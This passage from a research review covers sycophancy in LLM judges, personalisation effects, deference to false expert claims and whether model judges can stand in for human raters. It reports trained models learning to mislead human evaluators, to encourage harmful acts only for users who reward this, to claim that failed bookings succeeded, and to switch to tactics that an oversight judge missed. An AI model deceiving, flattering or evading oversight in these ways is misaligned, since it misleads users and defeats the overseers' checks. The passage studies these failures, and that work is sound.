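The rubrics may explain this. The one for realistic expectations penalised responses that failed to correct a user's unrealistic assumptions, while the opposite rubric rewarded enthusiasm for the user's goals. A judge following the second rubric would probably rate the umbrella shop highly. The effect seems to depend on whether the criteria reward agreement, so the main experiment shows how a rubric can cause sycophancy but not how often ordinary rubrics do.

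A developer could catch the worst cases by reading the rubric before using it. That may not be enough, since Google's Gemma rewarded sycophancy even under a constitution that discourages it.

### Answering a user with a known profile

The same paper includes a study of how personalisation affects models' answers. Many chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of an invented person to draw undeserved agreement. They varied what the model saw before the message.

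| What the model saw first | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| A profile of a very different person | +0.35 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The person's profile, then that technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The person's profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |

Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile had almost no effect, so the models were reacting to the match between the profile and the message. A long conversation without a profile also raised the rate by about two points if it was personal, even when it came from someone else.

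The researchers expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use, because they wrote the messages to suit the invented people, who state their preferences more clearly and consistently than real users do. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that profiles increase agreement. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with users who were clearly in the wrong 67.5% of the time, and adding one raised the rate by 19.5%.

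These results don't show how a judge would use a user's profile. A developer might provide one to help the judge predict which reply that user would choose. If the user likes agreement, a judge that predicts accurately would reward agreement.

### The same post from a stranger and from the user

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared a model's verdict on a stranger with its reply when that stranger is the user. They gave seven models 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. They first asked each model, in five different ways, to comment on the narrator's actions as an outsider, and took the majority verdict. They then sent the model the post on its own, as if the user had written it.

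In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, but the juror kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. Judging as an outsider, a model called this highly unethical. When the juror was the user, the model remarked on how surprising and intense the experience must have been, and suggested that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the narrator had done wrong, and its labels agreed well with those of three human experts. When the narrator became the user, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical verdicts, and they very rarely became more critical.

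Some of this change may not be sycophancy, because only the first request asked for an opinion of the narrator's actions. A model given only the post may have left out its criticism because nobody had asked for it.

The next part of the study avoids this problem. The models always received the post as a user's message, and the researchers added a line to their instructions about how the user had been feeling lately. Every feeling tested made the models withhold more criticism on average. Loneliness had the largest effect, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3, and even joy added 7.8. Claude reacted little to these descriptions. But when users mentioned their distress themselves in an earlier message, it withheld criticism 16 percentage points more often than when feelings weren't mentioned.

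Li and colleagues also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models almost never switched from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it, but they often stopped taking a position when the user was upset. The researchers call this "evasive sycophancy". Among opinions that GPT-4o had rejected as an outsider, the share on which it took no position rose by 63.2 points when the user was angry, though that figure comes from only about 38 posts.

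A model judge normally reads the user's message as an outsider, so it might detect the flaw in the umbrella plan more readily than an assistant that has to answer the seller. But being an outsider isn't enough to prevent a bias towards agreement, because the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were outsiders too and still showed it. A model can also judge that the juror behaved badly and still prefer the gentle reply.

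### A rebuttal or a side-by-side comparison

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison between answering and judging. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. When two models disagreed on a question, the researchers showed one of them the other's answer and reasoning, either as a rebuttal from a user or with both answers side by side for the model to judge. They also tried a bare assertion from the user, such as "The answer should be C."

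| How the model saw the other answer | Switched to it | Switched when first answer was right | Switched when first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 44% | 31% | 56% |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 56% | 45% | 66% |
| User's bare assertion | 85% | 76% | 93% |

These are averages over the eight models. Seven of them switched more often in response to the user's full rebuttal than in the side-by-side comparison, although the overall difference was not statistically significant for two of the seven. GPT-4o mini switched more often as a judge (46% of the time) than in conversation (38%).

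The models were therefore usually less deferential as judges, but this improved their accuracy only slightly. About half of the first answers were right, and whenever the first answer was wrong, the other answer was right, so the table implies that the side-by-side comparison raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, the full rebuttal by 11 and the bare assertion by 9. When the models gave way to a user, they corrected more mistakes than they did as judges, but they also introduced more.

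The comparison leaves out the user when the model acts as a judge, so it doesn't show how information about which answer the user prefers affects the model's judgement. Each question also has one correct answer, unlike most requests for advice or feedback.

### Judges that hear an opinion first

A judge may defer to an opinion it is given before deciding. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving a database. The judges could run code and inspect files to check the agent's work. In some runs, the researchers added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it.

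A false expert note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In 67% to 75% of these errors by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated and stated the right conclusion before going along with the expert, so lack of evidence was not the reason.

Brown and colleagues varied the note to find out what gave it influence:

- An assertion that the work had a certain fault had far more effect than a request to check for that fault.
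- An opinion from a domain expert had the most influence and one from an earlier model judge the least.
- "Definitely" had more effect than "likely", and "might" had the least.
- A note that named a source but gave no opinion had about as much effect as filler text.

Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

For four of the five types of task, a false claim of failure misled the judges more often than a false claim of success, so this deference isn't a general tendency to be nice. If judges show the same deference in preference comparisons, they could favour a reply that agrees with the user because they treat the user's claim as true. When the umbrella seller asks whether it isn't obvious that shoppers prefer a specialist, the judge reads her confident claim before either reply. But she isn't an expert reviewer,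 and the experiment didn't include users' opinions, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Judges challenged after their verdict

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested how model judges respond when someone disputes their verdicts. Nine models made judgements such as whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. The researchers then challenged each verdict, for example by expressing mild doubt or claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed, and repeated the same challenge for up to ten turns. In another version, a second model argued with the judge and adapted its case to the judge's replies.

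On average across the nine judges, the invented reviewers changed 19% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task, and the adaptive opponent changed 62% to 91%. Asking again with trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of each judge's verdicts.

Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges were for the worse, as were 70% of those under the adaptive opponent. If a judge starts out right 60% of the time and changes its mind at random, 60% of its changes will be for the worse, so these judges weren't necessarily especially willing to abandon correct verdicts. But a judge that weighed the challenges well would have done better. Kim and Khashabi's models did, giving up wrong answers more readily than right ones, perhaps because they were reading another model's actual reasoning.

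The researchers chose borderline cases, which exaggerates some of the rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive opponent did about as well as before. The researchers didn't put the same challenges to people, so human raters might give way just as often. In most preference comparisons, nobody argues with the judge after its verdict, but a user appealing an automated moderation decision could.

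## Whether a model judge can stand in for human raters

A model judge can replace human raters for two purposes. A developer may want to know which of two chatbots gives better business advice. A judge for that job should ignore compliments on the umbrella seller's courage and check whether a reply mentions the rent. A researcher may instead want to know what happens to a chatbot trained on the votes of people like the seller. That judge has to vote as she would, even if that means favoring a reply because it praises her.

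A model judge can be good at measuring quality but bad at simulating human raters, or the other way around. Suppose people choose the flattering version of a reply 59% of the time when the flattery is the only difference from the plain one. A judge that chooses it 50% of the time measures quality well but simulates people poorly, and a judge that chooses it 59% of the time does the reverse. A judge that chooses it 80% of the time, like those in the flattery study, does both poorly.

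### What the wrong judge does to a training experiment

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that wins a share p of its comparisons has a reward advantage of

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(βd), where β is the strength of training. The table shows the result for a chatbot that flatters in 20% of its replies before training.

| Flattering reply wins | Reward advantage | Flattery after training, β = 1 | Flattery after training, β = 3 |
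|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 26% | 43% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 50% | 94% |

Suppose a researcher trains the chatbot on the verdicts of a judge with an 80% preference for flattery, sees flattery rise to 94%, and concludes that training on human votes would do the same. If people's real preference is 50%, that conclusion is false, because training on their votes would have changed nothing. If it is 59%, the researcher is right that flattery rises but reports a rise of 74 percentage points instead of 23. If the judge's preference were 50% and people's were 59%, the researcher would conclude that training on human votes is harmless when it would more than double the flattery.

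When flattery competes with accuracy, a model judge can even push training in the wrong direction. Suppose getting the seller's sums right adds 0.8 to a reply's score, in log-odds, for both people and the judge. At people's 59% preference for flattery, a reply that flatters her but gets the sums wrong scores 0.44 lower than a plain, correct one, so training on their ratings makes such replies rarer. At the judge's 80%, it scores 0.59 higher, so training makes them more common.

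These conversions assume that the preference is the same in every pair. Shapira and colleagues show that the average win rate can be misleading when the preference varies, because a reward model has to fit the log-odds (the d above), and a few lopsided pairs can shift the average log-odds a lot. If flattering replies win 58% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 3% in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd, they win 52.5% overall, but their average reward advantage is slightly negative, at about −0.06.

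### Training experiments with real and simulated raters

Two experiments from 2024 tested what training against approval does, one with human evaluators and one with simulated users.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. During training, automatic stand-ins for human raters rewarded the models. People then had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program to judge whether the answers were correct.

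| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | up 18.3 points |

The models became hardly any more accurate, so they had apparently learned only to make their answers look right. Like flattery, this is a failure in which training rewards whatever wins approval.

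For the programs, the researchers designed their stand-in to judge as people do. In a pilot study, human evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the reward was for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Because it reproduced people's mistakes, it matched their verdicts more closely than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

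The reward models that stood in for human raters on the story questions were much worse. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found from the code that these reward models were never given the stories, whereas the human evaluators had a passage to consult. The model in training was given extracts too short to determine the answer to 86–88% of the questions. In a rerun, it learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

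The re-examination repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since people can't check everything either. That is partly fair, but people who can skim a passage for three minutes still have more information than a reward model given none of it. The rerun did not include human evaluators, so it can't show whether they would still have accepted more wrong answers. The programming result has held up better, although the code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

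In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users rather than real people. Another copy of the same model played most of these users. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed.

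The researchers decided how the simulated users would vote, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward such advice. It shows what training does to a model if some users reward it, and for that the simulated users only have to resemble a small minority of real ones. Estimating how much sycophancy ordinary votes produce would require simulated users who resemble real users much more closely.

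Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their work lacks real users and cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support. The re-examination, on which Carroll advised, has since weakened that support.

They also tried GPT-4o mini as a judge of quality, having it remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked in some scenarios and backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the judge in place, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, which the judge was less likely to catch.

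Later evidence comes from real users. OpenAI had used their thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025, though that update combined several changes. In *PRISM-X*, a controlled experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the ratings in PRISM, then invited 530 of the people who had supplied those ratings to compare the trained models with untrained ones, without knowing which was which.

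The participants preferred the trained models, which were also half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after allowing for length and three other traits. For specific, tailored content, the increase was 4.88 points. Training on real approval increased sycophancy, but by much less than Williams and colleagues' work with simulated users might suggest. The sycophancy scores came from a model, GPT-5.4, and the link with ratings is only a correlation.

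### How well models imitate individual raters

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. It received the participant's demographic details, values and wishes for how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations, one with each model, and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

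| | The person | GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the person's favourite model | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Put the model in the first position top | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Put the model in the last position top | 29% | 15% | 7% |

Random guessing would pick the favourite 25% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so that is a realistic upper limit. The researchers had shuffled the positions, so GPT-4o's preference for whatever came first was bias.

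Across all participants, the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ones. Correlations this high are easier to reach with only four models to rank, and the version given people's conversations still put the top two in the wrong order. A developer could use a simulation like this to learn roughly which models people like, but not what a particular user wants.

GPT-4o's response to sycophancy was close to people's and not significantly different. For people, each extra point of sycophancy multiplied a model's odds of coming first by 1.18, which would give it about 54% of the votes against an otherwise equal rival. GPT-4o favored relationship-seeking, meaning attempts to act as a companion and build an emotional connection, less than people did. Each extra point of relationship-seeking multiplied the odds by 1.12 for people but by about 0.96 for GPT-4o.

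The finding about relationship-seeking fits the view that warmth sways models less than human raters. The finding about sycophancy seems to conflict with the flattery study, in which GPT-4o was one of three judges that strongly favoured agreement. But those judges were not told to answer as a particular person, and they compared rewritten pairs instead of natural conversations. A model may favour agreement less when asked to vote as a particular person than when asked which reply is better. Nobody seems to have tried both instructions on the same pairs.

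A simulated user's conversations can be unrealistic even when its votes are realistic. When GPT-4o played the user, its messages scored 3.41 out of 10 for sycophancy towards the chatbot, compared with 1.18 for people's, and the chatbots' replies to it were also more sycophantic. In human conversations, sycophancy on either side tended to be followed by more on the other, but when the simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became slightly less so. An experiment that used these simulated users to study how flattery builds up over a conversation would therefore get the wrong answer, even if they voted exactly as people do.

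Other comparisons have found similar problems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers of an airline or a shop. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining, and they rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. This generosity would distort an experiment that uses thumbs-up ratings, but not one that asks raters to compare responses. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers, except among the GPT models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing tasks. Combining models with complementary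 behaviour narrowed it somewhat.

Models given detailed information about a person have had mixed success in predicting that person's answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave models people's answers to hundreds of questions and had them predict the same people's answers to others. The best version was right 71.7% of the time, or 88% as often as people matched their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used the same approach in 19 new studies, but the correlation between people's responses and those of their simulated counterparts averaged only 0.20.

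The two results are compatible. If most people answer a question the same way, a model can be right most of the time by predicting the common answer for everyone. The correlation measures whether the model can tell people apart, which it mostly couldn't. This matters for research on flattery because a chatbot can learn to flatter only the users who reward it, and a simulation in which everyone votes like the average person would contain no such users.

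### A check before replacing people

A researcher can test in advance whether a model can replace one of several human raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's, and compares agreement before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, a model passes if the swap raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The test works even if different people labelled different items, unlike the earlier test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

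A model could pass this test and still be badly wrong about flattery. One reply was more complimentary than the other in only 14% of MultiPref's pairs, so a bias that appeared only there could easily be missed. The test also uses human agreement as its standard, so if people reward flattery, a model that does the same will match them well. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people agree with one another clearly more than chance would predict, and the raters in the flattery study did not.

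Each cue therefore needs a check of its own, which could go as follows:

1. Make matched pairs for flattery, agreement, warm tone and emotional argument separately, for instance by adding the cue to a reply and then taking it out again. Keep messages in which the user is right apart from those in which the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the reward for agreement can change direction between the two, so a combined figure could hide it.
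2. Where possible, have people rate replies to messages they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters reward sycophancy more, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will favour the reply that shares it. They have not tested this.
3. Give people and models the same question and the same option to call a tie. Show the model each pair in both orders.
4. Test several judges, preferably from different companies, and report each one separately. Averaging them won't remove a bias they share.

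First-person raters need not be very expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for 52-minute sessions, or about £10 a person, and each participant compared replies to four messages they had written.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose people choose the flattering reply 50% of the time and a judge chooses it 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each type of rater has to judge

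n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. A gap as wide as 50% against 80% would need only about 36 pairs, and a gap of five points about 1,560. With 100 pairs, the flattery study would probably have missed a gap much smaller than 19 points.

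The target of 390 pairs assumes one independent vote per pair, so asking a judge about the same 39 pairs ten times doesn't meet it. If a fifth of the votes are ties and the researcher leaves them out, the target rises to about 490 pairs. Testing four cues with 390 pairs each would require 1,560 human votes and cost about $2,000, based on Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison. Splitting the pairs by whether the user is right would double the cost.

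The standard a model judge should meet depends on its purpose. A judge used to measure quality should choose the flattering version about half the time when the two replies are equally good, and should usually reject a reply that agrees with a user who is wrong. One used to simulate human raters should come close to the human figure for every cue. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't establish this, because even with 390 pairs the 95% interval for the gap extends about seven points either way. A better test is to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and require the whole interval to fall within that limit.

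### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

A judge that fails to simulate a human rater may still be useful once its verdicts are corrected. Bridge, which estimates people's hidden score for a response from a judge's verdicts, can also predict how people would have voted. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels and tested it on held-out responses. Averaged over six judges, the corrected verdicts matched people's choices more often than the raw ones on both datasets, and their probabilities were closer to how people voted. Putting examples of human verdicts in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

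This was the simplest form of Bridge, which does not account for features such as length or tone. It rescales the judge's scores and adjusts the cutoffs between a win and a tie. That can lower a judge's confidence from 95% to a more realistic 70%, but it can't distinguish a flattering reply from a plain one. A judge with high confidence in the flattering reply will usually still favour it after the correction, only less strongly.

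Correcting for flattery itself requires adding it as a feature. If the judge gives flattery an advantage of 1.39 and people give it 0.36, Bridge should learn to subtract about one point from a flattering reply's score. A few hundred ordinary votes may not be enough to learn this, because so few pairs differ in compliments that 320 random pairs would include only about 50 informative ones. The matched pairs from the check would be a far more efficient sample. Agreement is harder to add than compliments because measuring it also requires the user's message.

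The same correction can do harm when the judge is meant to measure quality. If flattery doesn't affect a judge's scores but people choose the flattering reply 59% of the time, Bridge would add 0.36 to the score of every flattering reply, introducing a human weakness that the judge didn't have. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that the method can use other standards, such as a consensus of several people. For measuring quality, the labels should come from people who have no stake in the answer and enough time to check it. In the story task, evaluators with three minutes per answer misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before training, and a judge corrected to match them would make the same mistakes.

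Developers can also change the reward directly to stop training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change that would do this is to subtract a penalty whenever a response agrees with a user who is wrong. If agreement always earns the same advantage, the penalty equals that advantage, so it would be 1.39 for a judge that prefers agreement 80% of the time and 0.36 for people who prefer it 59% of the time. Shapira and colleagues have proved that this works in theory but haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult because users often hint at a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can look like a soft endorsement.
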